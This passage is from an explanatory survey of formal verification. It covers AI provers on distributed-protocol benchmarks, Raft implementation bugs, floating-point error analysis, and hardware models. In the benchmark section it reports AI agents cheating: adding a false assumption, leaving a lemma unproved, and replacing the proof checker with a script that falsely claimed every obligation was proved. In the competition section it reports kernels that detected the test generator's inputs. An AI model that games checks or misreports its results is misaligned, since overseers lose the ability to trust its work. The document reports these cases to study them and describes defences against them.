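| The other five | 6 of 8 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 23 of 60 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 1 |

All eight liveness proofs concern FLASH, so the totals are weak evidence that liveness is easier to prove than safety. A typical one shows that a waiting message eventually arrives. The proof assumes fairness, meaning that whatever stays possible eventually happens, so it mainly has to show that delivery stays possible. No model proved the ninth liveness target, that no processor waits forever in a protocol for updating address tables. Proving it requires showing that loops end and that other processors release their locks. In one attempt, Astra could not show that the actions it assumed to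 be fair were possible, a step that Metadata's *TLA-Verus* (2026) identifies as a weak point of TLAPS.

The most relevant figure for protocols that servers use to agree on a shared log is 10 of 45. Sol proved that etcd's version of Raft has one leader per term, but not that committed entries stay in the log. It proved nothing about ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service.

Cheng and colleagues counted 2,068 failed attempts across all models and settings. In 1,455 of them (70%), the proof was incomplete, usually because the agent had not found a strong enough invariant or had not connected its lemmas to the target. In another 537 (26%), the agent handed the target to TLAPS's automated provers without breaking it into steps, often after its own attempts had stalled. The other 76 included syntax errors, timeouts, false counterexamples and forbidden changes to the task.

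Writing a longer proof did not make up for lacking a good idea. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines about ZooKeeper's leaders and failed. Astra succeeded by treating both recorded votes and acknowledgments still in transit as claims of support for a leader. Its etcd proof similarly treated every vote, whether still in a message or already counted, as a ballot with a voter, a term and a candidate. It also tied delivered and counted ballots to what the voter had saved on disk. Together, these steps make the overlapping-majorities argument work even when servers crash.

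The only refinement target was to prove that a cache protocol called Wildfire obeys the memory rules of the Alpha processor, and nobody proved it. Sol proved only the case in which no processor ever makes a request.

Some agents cheated. Cheng and colleagues show three attempts:

- An agent added a false assumption, from which ZooKeeper's agreement property followed at once.
- An agent based a proof on a lemma and left out the lemma's own proof.
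- An agent replaced the proof checker with a short script that reported "All 214 obligations proved."

The benchmark's software blocks these by making the specification read-only, tracing every lemma a proof depends on, and checking the final file in a fresh environment with the original tools. These are sensible precautions for anyone who lets an AI prover run unattended.

Preparing the targets also turned up 46 problems in the specifications. The MongoDB specification allowed one transaction to use two routers with different read times, which breaks the guarantee that a transaction sees a single consistent snapshot. Model checking had missed this because the configuration it checked had only one router. For etcd, the theorem itself was wrong because it used the term in which a leader created an entry instead of the term in which the servers committed it.

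The verification tools can have bugs too. Konnov (2026), in *Who checks the model checkers?*, reports that people were still finding non-trivial bugs in TLA+'s two main model checkers in early 2026. Cheng and colleagues had to work around a bug in TLAPS. TLAPS also relies on the correctness of several automated provers, so its trusted base is larger than Lean's kernel.

### Bugs between the protocol and the code

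All of these proofs are about TLA+ models. Raft itself has had machine-checked proofs for years, but Lim's *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in every implementation that Antithesis tested. Antithesis sells a service that tests systems in simulation while injecting faults, so it has an interest in such findings, but it describes the bugs in enough detail for others to check.

The worst bug in HashiCorp's Raft library, which several widely used infrastructure tools depend on, breaks the election argument above by letting a server vote twice in the same term. The Raft paper assumes that a server handles one message at a time. To save time, HashiCorp's code handles heartbeats, the leader's regular signals that it is alive, on a separate thread. Suppose a server in term 3 receives a heartbeat for term 5 and a vote request for term 7 at nearly the same moment. The heartbeat thread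 checks that 5 is higher than 3 and prepares to update the term. Before it does, the main thread moves to term 7 and votes, and the heartbeat thread then sets the term back to 5. When the server reaches term 7 again, it has no record of its vote and can vote for someone else. In one test of three servers, node 2 voted for both of the others in term 286, and both became leader.

Two other bugs affected liveness. In one, a server that later became leader refused all requests until somebody restarted it. In the other, a server that had fallen behind kept receiving the same snapshot of the data and never caught up.

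In November 2026 Antithesis went on to prove properties of these designs. Its *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 inferred TLA+ models from the code of the HashiCorp and etcd libraries. People chose which features to include and reviewed the safety properties. The team then alternated between model checking, testing and attempts at proof, each of which exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. They fixed the bugs and refined the models until they could complete the proofs and every test run agreed with the models.

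The proofs establish that each term has at most one leader, that later leaders have every committed entry, and that all servers apply the same commands in the same order. They hold for the designs with Antithesis's fixes and workarounds, and only for the features in the models. For example, the etcd model includes membership changes, but HashiCorp's does not.

Sol had failed to prove most of the corresponding targets in TLAPS-Bench, but Antithesis used different protocol models and notes that the ones in TLAPS-Bench were not meant to be easy to prove things about. The test runs are the evidence that Antithesis's models still allow everything the code can do.

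### Comparing runs with the model

*Trace validation* compares a system's runs with its specification. Chamayou, Loillier and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools*. Each server logs its important events. A tool then merges the logs, generates the behaviours that fit the merged log, and checks whether the specification allows at least one of them. If it allows none, either the code or the specification is wrong.

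Matching the code to the model is often awkward, because several steps in the code may correspond to one step in the model. Decentralized Thoughts' *Reasoning about Distributed Protocols with Smart Casual Verification* (2025) describes this problem in work on Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, and states that the result is weaker than a formally verified implementation.

A refinement proof would cover every behaviour of the code, whereas trace validation checks only the runs that happened. Suppose a model of HashiCorp's library had each server handle one message at a time. The model would match every run in which a heartbeat and a vote request never overlapped, and one could use it to prove that no term has two leaders, but that proof would not cover runs in which they did overlap. Logs also usually omit some variables, so a run can pass because some values for them would fit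 the model, even if the real values were different.

Checking more runs of a system against its specification helps find bugs. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, continuously checks its production systems against TLA+ specifications. *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) reports that this exposed a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed. MongoDB has also tried the reverse, generating tests for its code from a specification.

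Proving that the code refines the specification would be better, but Merz (2025), in *Trace Validation for TLA+*, calls such proofs "tedious, if possible at all". The tedium wouldn't matter to an ideal prover that had a model of the programming language, the threads and the network.

### Bugs around verified code

Researchers have proved refinement down to code for systems that they wrote with proof in mind. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three of them, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16:

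| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the proved part and the operating system | 11 | A duplicated message overwrote newer data with older data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal at the wrong moment made a tool accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a duplicated request to take effect twice |
| Protocols | 0 | |

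The last row is a strong result for verification, because mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. Most of the bugs in the verified systems came from a few hundred lines of code at the edges of the proof. For example, Verdi's server crashed when a network read returned only part of a request. Chapar assumed a reliable network but sent its updates over UDP, which can lose or repeat packets. After one lost packet, a server's clients might never see that update or later ones that depended on it.

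Sixteen bugs in three research prototypes are too few to estimate proportions precisely. But judging by the bugs' causes, a better prover would probably help mostly with the shim layer, and only if it had an accurate model of the operating system's calls.

### Operators and upgrades

Operators can break a proof's assumptions without changing the service's code. Suppose servers A and B in a three-server Raft group have committed an entry that C hasn't received yet. B's disk fails, and an operator replaces it and restarts B under its old name with an empty log. If A then becomes briefly unreachable, B and C form a majority and can elect C as leader, losing the committed entry. Raft's proof assumes that disks survive crashes. The operator should have removed B from the group and added it again as a new member.

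Wrong settings can do similar damage. If two servers start with different lists of members, they can elect two leaders, as in the change from three servers to five. If candidates wait only 150 milliseconds for votes and a round trip between the servers takes 200, each candidate starts another election before the replies to the last one arrive. Some theorems hold only under certain settings. The snapshot target for MongoDB in TLAPS-Bench assumes that transactions use the "snapshot" level of consistency, so a completed proof would not cover a client that requests a weaker level.

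Upgrades create another gap, because operators usually replace the software on one server at a time to keep the service running. For minutes or days the group runs two versions, and separate proofs about each version do not cover the mixture. Suppose the new version adds a command, "add 10 but never exceed 100", and the old version skips commands it doesn't recognise. A balance of 50 becomes 60 on the upgraded servers and stays at 50 on the others. The copies now differ even though Raft's safety property holds, since all the servers have applied the same log in the same order.

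An ideal prover could handle a group of machines running two software versions if somebody gave it both versions and a specification of what each must guarantee to the other. It could also prove that a service survives any operator mistake on a given list. Engineers would have to choose the mistakes, and no protocol can survive some of them, such as erasing the disks of a majority of the servers.

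## Floating-point arithmetic

Computers do most of their numerical work in *floating-point* arithmetic, which represents a number as a whole number of limited size times a power of two. The computer rounds results that don't fit this format, so a program's answer can differ from that of the formula it implements, even on one machine with one thread. The IEEE 754 standard specifies how basic operations round, so a prover has an exact description to work from.

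### Rounding

The usual format for scientific work, *double precision*, keeps 53 binary digits. The number 0.1 has no finite binary expansion, just as 1/3 has no finite decimal one. The computer stores the nearest double instead, which is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ too large. IEEE 754 normally requires each addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to return the double nearest to the exact result. Because of these small errors, the grouping of a sum matters:

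| Sum | Bracketed part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 | 0.30000000000000004 | 0.6000000000000001 |
| 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The stored values of 0.2 and 0.3 add up to exactly 0.5 because their errors happen to cancel. The two results are neighbouring doubles, 2⁻⁵³ (about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶) apart.

Proofs about longer calculations usually rely on the *standard model* of rounding. If op is one of the four basic operations and fl(a op b) is the computed result, then

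fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u.

The constant u is 2⁻⁵³ for double precision, 2⁻²⁴ (about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸) for 32-bit single precision and 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) for 16-bit half precision. The double-precision value follows from the spacing of doubles, which are 2ᵏ⁻⁵² apart between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹. A real number in that range is at most 2ᵏ⁻⁵³ from the nearest double and is at least 2ᵏ, so the relative error is at most 2⁻⁵³.

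The standard model fails at the ends of the range. Results above about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ become infinity. Below about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the doubles stop getting closer together, so the relative error can be large. For example, squaring 10⁻²⁰⁰ gives 0, an error of 100%. In *FloatLib*, a floating-point library for Lean, George, Adkisson and Anandkumar (2026) proved the bound on relative error only for results above this lower limit. A proof that uses the standard model must show or assume that the program's values stay in range.

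### Three goals for a proof

A proof about numerical software can have one of three goals:

- **Conformity:** the program returns exactly the bits that IEEE 754 prescribes for its operations.
- **Accuracy:** the result is within a stated distance of the one that real arithmetic would give.
- **A scientifically right answer:** the simulated bridge sways as the real bridge does.

A program can conform to IEEE 754 and still be inaccurate. Double-precision numbers near 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ correctly returns 0 under the standard, although the exact answer is 1. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this rounding error from approximation error and from the problem's own sensitivity to small changes in its data. Approximation error, such as the error from stopping an infinite iteration after 20 steps, would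 remain even in exact arithmetic. A prover can help with all three, but no proof can establish that a program's equations describe the physical system, so an accurate program can still give the wrong answer about a bridge if its equations leave out the wind.

### Getting every bit right

Some conformity claims can be proved by checking every input. A function of one 32-bit number has 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, which a computer checking a million per second can finish in 72 minutes. The same computer would need about 585,000 years for a function of two such numbers. A function of two 8-bit numbers is easy to check because it has only 65,536 input pairs. George and colleagues use complete tables for these 8-bit operations, with every entry proved correct.

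Larger arithmetic units need a proof, and chip makers have had a strong reason to produce one since 1994, when the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The chip calculated quotients one digit at a time, using a table to choose each digit, and five entries that should have held 2 held 0. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Only about one in nine billion random divisions went wrong, so ordinary testing had little chance of finding the fault. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

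The natural invariant for this method is that, after each digit, the remainder is small enough for the later digits to account for it. The five wrong entries break this invariant, so a proof attempt would have failed at exactly those entries. Soon afterwards, J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann proved the division program of AMD's K5 processor correct, and AMD and Intel later verified other floating-point units. By 2023 a tool could prove a double-precision divider correct in seven and a half hours. Division suits proof well because its specification is one line long and undisputed.

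Functions such as the exponential, logarithm and sine are harder to round correctly. Suppose a library must round eˣ to four digits, and a first calculation gives 2.34950 with a possible error of 0.00001. The correct answer is 2.349 if the true value is just below 2.3495 and 2.350 if it is just above. Calculating more digits may show which is correct, or may give 2.3495000, which is still too close to tell. Nobody knows in advance how many extra digits a given input will need, a problem called the *table-maker's dilemma*.

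The process always ends for the exponential of a nonzero floating-point number, because the true value is irrational and so can't lie on the boundary. George and colleagues use this fact to prove correct rounding for exponentials in posits, an alternative number format, but they give no such proof for their faster exponential for ordinary binary formats. For single precision, an exhaustive search finds the hardest input. For double precision, mathematicians have used more sophisticated searches to find the hardest inputs of several common functions.

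IEEE 754 recommends but doesn't require correct rounding for functions such as the exponential, so two good libraries may disagree in the last digit. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) asked AI models to write 30 small programs (*kernels*) for graphics processors and to prove in Lean that each one gives exactly the same single-precision results as a reference program. The proofs treat the exponential as an unknown function, so they don't depend on how a library computes it. A kernel that computes 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) passes if it applies this function to the same value as the reference does. The theorem holds for any library as long as both programs use the same one, which may not be the case if the reference runs on an ordinary processor and the kernel on a graphics processor.

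The drawback is that the prover can't use any facts about exponentials. For example, it can't replace the formula with eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is equal in real arithmetic. That replacement would be wrong in floating-point arithmetic anyway, because at x = 100 in single precision, eˣ overflows to infinity, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN ("not a number"), whereas the original formula gives 1.

Claude Opus 5 completed the equality proofs for all 30 kernels and GPT-5.6 Terra for 18. Some failed proofs exposed differences from the reference that tests would probably have missed. Opus's kernel for replacing negative numbers with 0 left −0 unchanged, while the reference returned +0. Terra used a maximum function that ignores NaN, while the reference passes NaN on. Such differences are often harmless, but 1/(−0) is minus infinity, and a lost NaN can hide an earlier failure. The theorems are about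 a sequential translation of each kernel, so people also have to trust the translation. A separate tool that checks whether parallel threads interfere with each other passed only 23 of each model's kernels.

### Bounding the error

Accuracy proofs combine many small rounding errors into one bound. The usual example is the *dot product*, which multiplies two lists of n numbers pair by pair and adds the products. Each product goes through at most n roundings, one when the program computes it and up to n − 1 in the additions. Under the standard model, each rounding multiplies the product by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u.

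The combined factor is therefore at most (1 + u)ⁿ. Since 1 + u ≤ 1/(1 − u) and (1 − u)ⁿ ≥ 1 − nu, this is at most 1/(1 − nu), which equals 1 + nu/(1 − nu). The argument requires nu to be less than 1. The combined factor is also at least 1 − nu, so the total error satisfies

|error| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|).

For n = 1,000 terms in double precision, the error bound nu/(1 − nu) is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹³, small enough for almost any purpose. In half precision, the unit roundoff u is 1/2,048, so at 2,048 terms nu equals 1 and the bound is undefined. Sharper analyses remove the denominator, but they still allow an error of 100% at 2,048 terms.

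In half precision, 2,048 + 1 falls halfway between the representable numbers 2,048 and 2,050 and is rounded to 2,048. A program that adds 10,000 ones in sequence in this format therefore returns 2,048.

The bound also depends on the sizes of the terms, not the size of the answer. For (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶, it allows an error of about 6.7. The computed result of 0 is well within that bound but has no correct digits.

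Changing the algorithm can help far more than a better proof. If a program adds numbers in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, each number goes through at most l additions, where l is log₂n rounded up. The factor becomes lu/(1 − lu), which is 0.54% for 2,048 half-precision numbers.

In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues gave Claude a written proof of this bound and asked for a Lean version. The first attempt assumed one of the inequalities it was supposed to prove, allowed exponents of unlimited size and never defined the summation algorithm. The second allowed any value for l. Claude got the theorem right on the sixth attempt, after experts had supplied the algorithm and made the main design decisions. By contrast, OpenAI's Codex needed a single run of about four minutes to formalize an identity in exact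 real arithmetic. Most of the trouble with the floating-point theorem was in stating it, and Tekriwal and colleagues think experts are still needed for that step.

An error bound is also a much better standard for accepting software than a fixed set of tests. In the summer of 2026 a competition invited people and their AI agents to write fast *QR factorisation* kernels, which split a matrix into two simpler ones. The organisers' checker required the results to meet two error tolerances. The winning kernel passed every official test and ran 107 times faster than the baseline, which used NVIDIA's routine. Fountoulakis and colleagues then applied the same checker to 1,050 further cases from the organisers' own generator:

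| Kernel | Failures in 1,050 cases |
|---|---|
| 1st place | 155 |
| 2nd place | 46 |
| 3rd place | 327 |
| 4th place | 3 |
| 5th place | 357 |
| Baseline | 0 |

Four of the five kernels contained code to detect the generator's matrices and treat them specially. One skipped a quarter of the columns when it detected a particular kind of matrix.

### Long and chaotic computations

A worst-case bound must cover the case where every rounding error goes in the same direction. For a dot product of a million terms in single precision, it permits an error of about 6%. In practice, rounding errors usually go in both directions and partly cancel. If they were independent and averaged zero, the total error would typically grow with the square root of the number of terms instead of the number itself, giving about 0.006%. Probabilistic analyses formalize this with bounds that hold with high probability.

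Such a bound is often a much better prediction, but it assumes that rounding is random. Ordinary rounding is deterministic, and the program that adds 10,000 ones makes the same error at every step after 2,048. Some newer formats make the assumption much more reasonable by offering *stochastic rounding*, which rounds up or down at random so that the errors average zero. FloatLib supports such modes, but so far it includes proofs only that they return representable numbers, not that their errors average zero.

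In chaotic computations, the actual error grows exponentially. One example is repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). A small error roughly doubles at each step on average, so an initial error of 2⁻⁵³ grows to the size of the answer in about 50 steps. After that, no prover could find a useful error bound, because the computed value is wrong. Each extra binary digit of precision delays this by about one step.

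*Backward error* measures how much the inputs would have to change to make the computed result exactly right, rather than how far the result is from the exact answer. The derivation above shows that the computed dot product is the exact dot product of slightly different lists, in which no entry of the first list has changed by more than a fraction nu/(1 − nu). If the inputs are measurements with six reliable digits, a change of 10⁻¹³ is irrelevant. Any large error in the answer then comes from the problem's sensitivity to its inputs, and a better program wouldn't fix it without better data.

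For some chaotic systems, mathematicians can similarly prove that a computed path stays close to an exact path with a slightly different starting point. That may be enough for estimating long-run averages, but not for predicting the weather on a particular day. Whoever commissions the proof has to say which they need.

### Compilers, threads and graphics processors

The bounds above apply to a particular sequence of operations, which a compiler may change. Many processors have a *fused multiply-add* instruction, which computes ab + c with one rounding instead of two. Suppose a = 1 + 2⁻³⁰, b = 1 − 2⁻³⁰ and c = −1 in double precision. The exact product ab is 1 − 2⁻⁶⁰, which rounds to 1, so separate multiply and add instructions return 0. The fused instruction returns −2⁻⁶⁰. Fusing is usually more accurate, but it can invalidate a proof that relies on the exact bits of the unfused result.

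*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes a compiler whose model defines fused multiply-add instructions as a multiplication followed by an addition, each rounded separately, in both the source language and the machine. A processor that rounds only once can produce a different result from the one the compiler's correctness theorem predicts.

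Compilers also have "fast-math" options that let them treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. *Compensated summation*, for instance, recovers the digits lost in each addition by computing an expression that would always be zero in real arithmetic. With such an option on, the compiler may delete that expression and lose the extra accuracy. Some of these options also replace very small results with zero. George and colleagues proved that subtracting two positive numbers within a factor of two of each other gives an exact result, but the theorem fails if tiny results become zero. A program that checks that x and y differ before dividing by x − y could then still divide by zero.

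The order in which a parallel program adds numbers may depend on which thread finishes first, so the result can vary between runs. Unless its programmers fix the order, no one can prove that such a program always returns particular bits. The bound nu/(1 − nu) still holds, because no product goes through more than n roundings in any order. An accuracy bound is therefore often a more sensible goal for parallel code.

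Another remedy is to round only at the end. For posits, George and colleagues proved that an accumulator 16 times as wide as the numbers can exactly hold any sum of fewer than 2³¹ products. The order of addition then doesn't affect the result, though the accumulator for 32-bit numbers takes 512 bits of storage.

Floating-point arithmetic is harder to verify on graphics processors. Their matrix units multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction, and Fountoulakis and colleagues point out that manufacturers may not fully specify how these units do arithmetic. A proof must account for how many digits the unit keeps, the order in which it adds and when it rounds. In 2025 Valpey and colleagues published a formal model of three generations of NVIDIA's matrix units, which they used to investigate these details.

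### Proofs over the real numbers

Much verified numerical software avoids these problems by proving a theorem about something other than the floating-point computation. For example, *LeanBET* (2026) presents a verified program for calculating the surface areas of materials. Its algorithm is written once, in a form that accepts different kinds of number. The correctness proof covers the version that uses real numbers, which Lean can't compute with directly, but the program runs with floating-point numbers.

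Proving an algorithm correct over the real numbers is useful because it rules out mistakes in the algorithm itself, but the theorem does not apply to the floating-point program that runs. Rounding can change the results of comparisons as well as final digits. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3 is true for real numbers but false in double precision. A program that uses such a test to select data could select different data than the proven algorithm would.

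Verifiers that neglect rounding have given wrong guarantees about neural networks. A typical guarantee is that no small change to an image will change the label a network gives it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims about an already trained network. They also constructed networks that made a different kind of verifier give wrong results. One remedy is to model the arithmetic accurately in both the network and the verifier, which may itself use floating point. Another is to allow a safety margin for rounding, but some true guarantees then become unprovable.

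### Support in Lean and Rocq

Rocq has had good tools for this work for years, whereas most of Lean's are new:

| Tool | Proof assistant | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Flocq | Rocq | A general theory of rounding and verified binary arithmetic |
| Gappa | Rocq | Automatic error bounds, with proofs that Rocq can check |
| VCFloat2, LAProof | Rocq | Error bounds that connect to proofs about C programs |
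| FloatLib | Lean | Verified arithmetic in many formats |
| VSCL | Lean | Error analysis of numerical algorithms |

Until August 2026, Lean's own floating-point type, Float, was *opaque*, meaning that the kernel could neither compute with its values nor reason about them without extra axioms, according to Lean's reference manual. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a user asked how to prove that NaN is unequal to itself, as IEEE 754 requires. The only way was to run compiled code and trust the result. Float was opaque because the developers wanted it to be fast and almost nobody at the time had a use for theorems about it, according to an earlier exchange in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023).

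This probably explains why the instructions for MAESTRO (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes programs together with their Lean proofs, forbid the code-writing agent to use Float. The paper gives no separate reason for the ban, but lists it with unsafe code and opaque values under a requirement that every program be "kernel-checkable". Programs that used the old Float could not meet this requirement.

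Lean has now largely removed an obstacle to verifying basic floating-point arithmetic. Version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) defined Float by a logical model, and the kernel can check that 0.1 + 0.2 differs from 0.3. In September, version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026) connected more conversions to the model. Exponentials and similar functions remain outside the model.

Specification reviewers need to know that Lean now has two kinds of equality for floating-point numbers. Logical equality compares the stored bits, so a NaN equals itself and 0 differs from −0. The IEEE 754 comparison gives the opposite answer in both cases.

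FloatLib builds on the new model. It proves that its fast software routines return exactly what their specifications require, and more than 102 million comparisons with a standard test program found no differences. It does not verify the processor's own floating-point instructions.

AI agents are also formalizing the underlying theory. Fountoulakis and colleagues found that only 13 of about 182,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, were about numerical methods. Their library, VSCL, has 1.7 million lines of AI-written Lean, including selected results from all 28 chapters of Nicholas Higham's standard textbook on numerical accuracy. They gave an agent 60 statements from research papers to prove, three times with VSCL and three times without. All 360 attempts succeeded, and VSCL more than halved the time when it contained useful results.

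*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) builds on LAProof to prove in Rocq that neural-network robustness guarantees still hold under floating-point rounding. The author developed the proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, then audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements.

Finding the proof is rarely the main obstacle in textbook error analysis, but connecting it to a running program is still unfinished work. VSCL's bounds assume the standard model, with no overflow or underflow, and Fountoulakis and colleagues have not yet linked them to concrete arithmetic and compiled code. An AI prover could do much of that work where IEEE 754 or a processor's documentation specifies how every operation rounds. If a matrix unit is undocumented, someone first has to find out what it computes.

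## The boundary between software and hardware

Several descriptions of the same computation lie between a program's source code and a working chip. A proof can connect two neighbouring descriptions only if both exist in mathematical form. The chip is a physical object, so a proof cannot connect it to any of them.

| Step | What people can prove | What they still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program meets its specification | The model of the programming language is right |
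| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code does | The models of both languages are right |
| Machine code | The compiled program meets its specification | The models of the processor and operating system are right |
| Instruction set | Every program that uses these instructions has some property | The chip design carries out the instructions correctly |
| Chip design | The circuit carries out each instruction correctly | The factory builds that circuit |
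| Manufactured chip | Nothing | The chip works and keeps working |

A proof about machine code avoids the first two assumptions, and there is good reason to avoid trusting a compiler. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes an engineer who asked Claude agents, 50 at a time, to read LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang and Rust, and look for bugs. The agents reported a bug every four minutes in the part that generates code for AMD graphics processors, and almost two a minute in the part for x86. Some were miscompiles, in which the compiled program does something different from the source. Most are probably triggered only by unusual code, but a proof about source code doesn't exclude any of them.

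The seL4 team used GCC without having to verify it. They proved theorems about the C code, compiled the code with GCC, and then used automated tools to prove that the resulting binary matched the C. This last proof has to be repeated for each new binary.

A compiled program also contains code that its programmers didn't write. The memory error mentioned earlier was in Lean's runtime, which is code of this kind. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes finding the error by fuzzing a verified version of zlib.

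### The libcrux dispute

Unverified code is often the code that adapts a program to particular processors. libcrux is a partly verified cryptographic library written in Rust by the company Cryspen. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that its code for ML-DSA, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, produced different keys and signatures from the same seed on two ARM machines.

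Apple's processors have an instruction that speeds up the SHA-3 hash function by combining two numbers and rotating the bits of the result. Valsorda's other machine has an Ampere Altra server processor, which lacks this instruction, so libcrux used an unverified fallback written with ordinary instructions. The fallback passed the wrong arguments, which corrupted the hashes and everything computed from them.

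In *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic software, accuses Cryspen of advertising the library as formally verified and free of bugs, then fixing this bug without telling users. An outsider, Joe Birr-Pixton, filed the only security advisory. Symbolic Software also reported five other defects in Cryspen's libraries. In one, verified decryption code correctly returned an error for a malformed message, but an unverified wrapper turned the error into a crash.

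In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, which gives Cryspen's account, Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026) says he wrote the faulty fallback himself and tested the library on newer ARM machines, which never ran the fallback. At that point nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. He reports a similar pattern over nine years of HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source. Its specifications turned out to be wrong twice, but users more often found bugs in 1,800 lines of unverified C, for example in code that handles processors' different byte orders.

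The two accounts agree on what caused the wrong results but differ over whether Cryspen described its guarantees honestly. Cryspen's decision to rewrite its documentation and advisory policy suggests that the criticism had some merit. But Symbolic Software is wrong to say that verification tools can't reason about this kind of code. The missing instruction has a one-line definition, and proving that a fallback matches it would be easy, but nobody had verified that part of the code. Running the library's standard tests on an older ARM machine would also have exposed the bug.

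### One binary on one processor

A proof about a whole binary has to cover any fallback that the program can run, so it depends heavily on the processor. The x86 proof that the security firm Zellic published on 30 October 2026 is an example.

The program in Zellic's proof uses glibc, the C library on most Linux systems. glibc contains several versions of common routines and picks one to suit the processor when a program starts. Anthropic's RISC-V programs used musl, a much simpler library. Leip compares their versions of `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text:

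| | glibc on Zellic's x86 processor | musl on RISC-V |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 316 | 14 |
| Jumps | 45 | 4 |
| Returns | 12 | 1 |

The proof had to cover this routine because glibc calls it during start-up. Before a simple C program reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V.

Zellic's theorem covers every run of the program, from when Linux loads it until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output. Any run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. The theorem allows a run to crash or get stuck during start-up, but restricts what the program may have written by then.

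The conditions include that:

- the processor matches the one in Zellic's development machine;
- the kernel never refuses certain requests for memory;
- a small piece of code that Linux adds to each process is a particular version, or is absent;
- nothing outside the process interferes with it.

On a different x86 processor, glibc might choose another `strcmp`, and the theorem wouldn't apply even though the binary was identical. An ideal prover could handle this by repeating the proof for every version, since the binary contains them all. But it couldn't rule out interference from other programs this way. For example, a debugger with enough privileges can change a program's memory at any point, and whether one is running depends on the operating system and its administrator.

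### Writing down an instruction set

All proofs about machine code need a model of what each instruction does. Here is one for JALR, the RISC-V jump instruction that SP1 got wrong:

```
target = X[rs1] + offset
X[rd]  = PC + 4
PC     = target with its lowest bit set to 0
```

X[rs1] and X[rd] are registers, and PC is the address of the current instruction. Before it jumps, JALR saves the address of the following instruction so the program can return there.

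The order of the first two lines matters if rs1 and rd are the same register. Suppose the instruction at address 100 uses register 5 for both, with an offset of 0, and register 5 holds 4,096. The processor should jump to 4,096 and leave 104 in register 5. If the model saved the return address first, it would jump to 104 instead. An English description can easily leave the order unclear, but a formal definition has to specify it.

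Sail is a language for defining processor instruction sets. Tools can turn one Sail definition into an emulator, tests and input for several proof assistants. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, engineers with no background in formal methods could write Sail themselves. This helped make the definition the design document itself, rather than a later translation that might differ from the design. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V standard, has adopted a Sail definition as its reference model.

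Arm had already defined its instructions in an in-house language called ASL. The Cambridge researchers and a colleague at Arm wrote a program that translates ASL into Sail, then ran the resulting emulator on the tests Arm uses to check whether a processor complies with its architecture. For a later Arm prototype called Morello, the team also generated tests from the definition itself. A tool explored the paths through each instruction's definition, and a solver found inputs that would follow each path. An instruction that behaves differently when an address is out of bounds would therefore get tests for both cases. Comparing the results exposed bugs in Arm's definition, in implementations of Morello and in the team's own tools.

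For x86, researchers have had to work mostly from manuals. Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) formalised 3,155 instruction variants that ordinary programs can use on Intel's Haswell processors. They ran more than 7,000 tests of individual instructions, as well as a set of difficult compiler-testing programs, and found errors in both the reference manual and earlier formal models.

That is only about two tests per variant, a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Most mistakes in a model probably affect many inputs, so a few well-chosen tests find most of them. But a model can pass every test and still be wrong. While verifying xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, researchers found a bug in the RISC-V Sail model and another in the tool that converts Sail to Lean.

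Programming languages need the same kind of check. OpenNET reports that Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of CPython, the standard implementation. The team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

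### The CHERI proof and its limits

Researchers can also use an instruction-set model to prove properties of every program that could run on a processor. The best example concerns CHERI, a set of extensions that make hardware check how programs use memory. Morello is Arm's prototype of CHERI.

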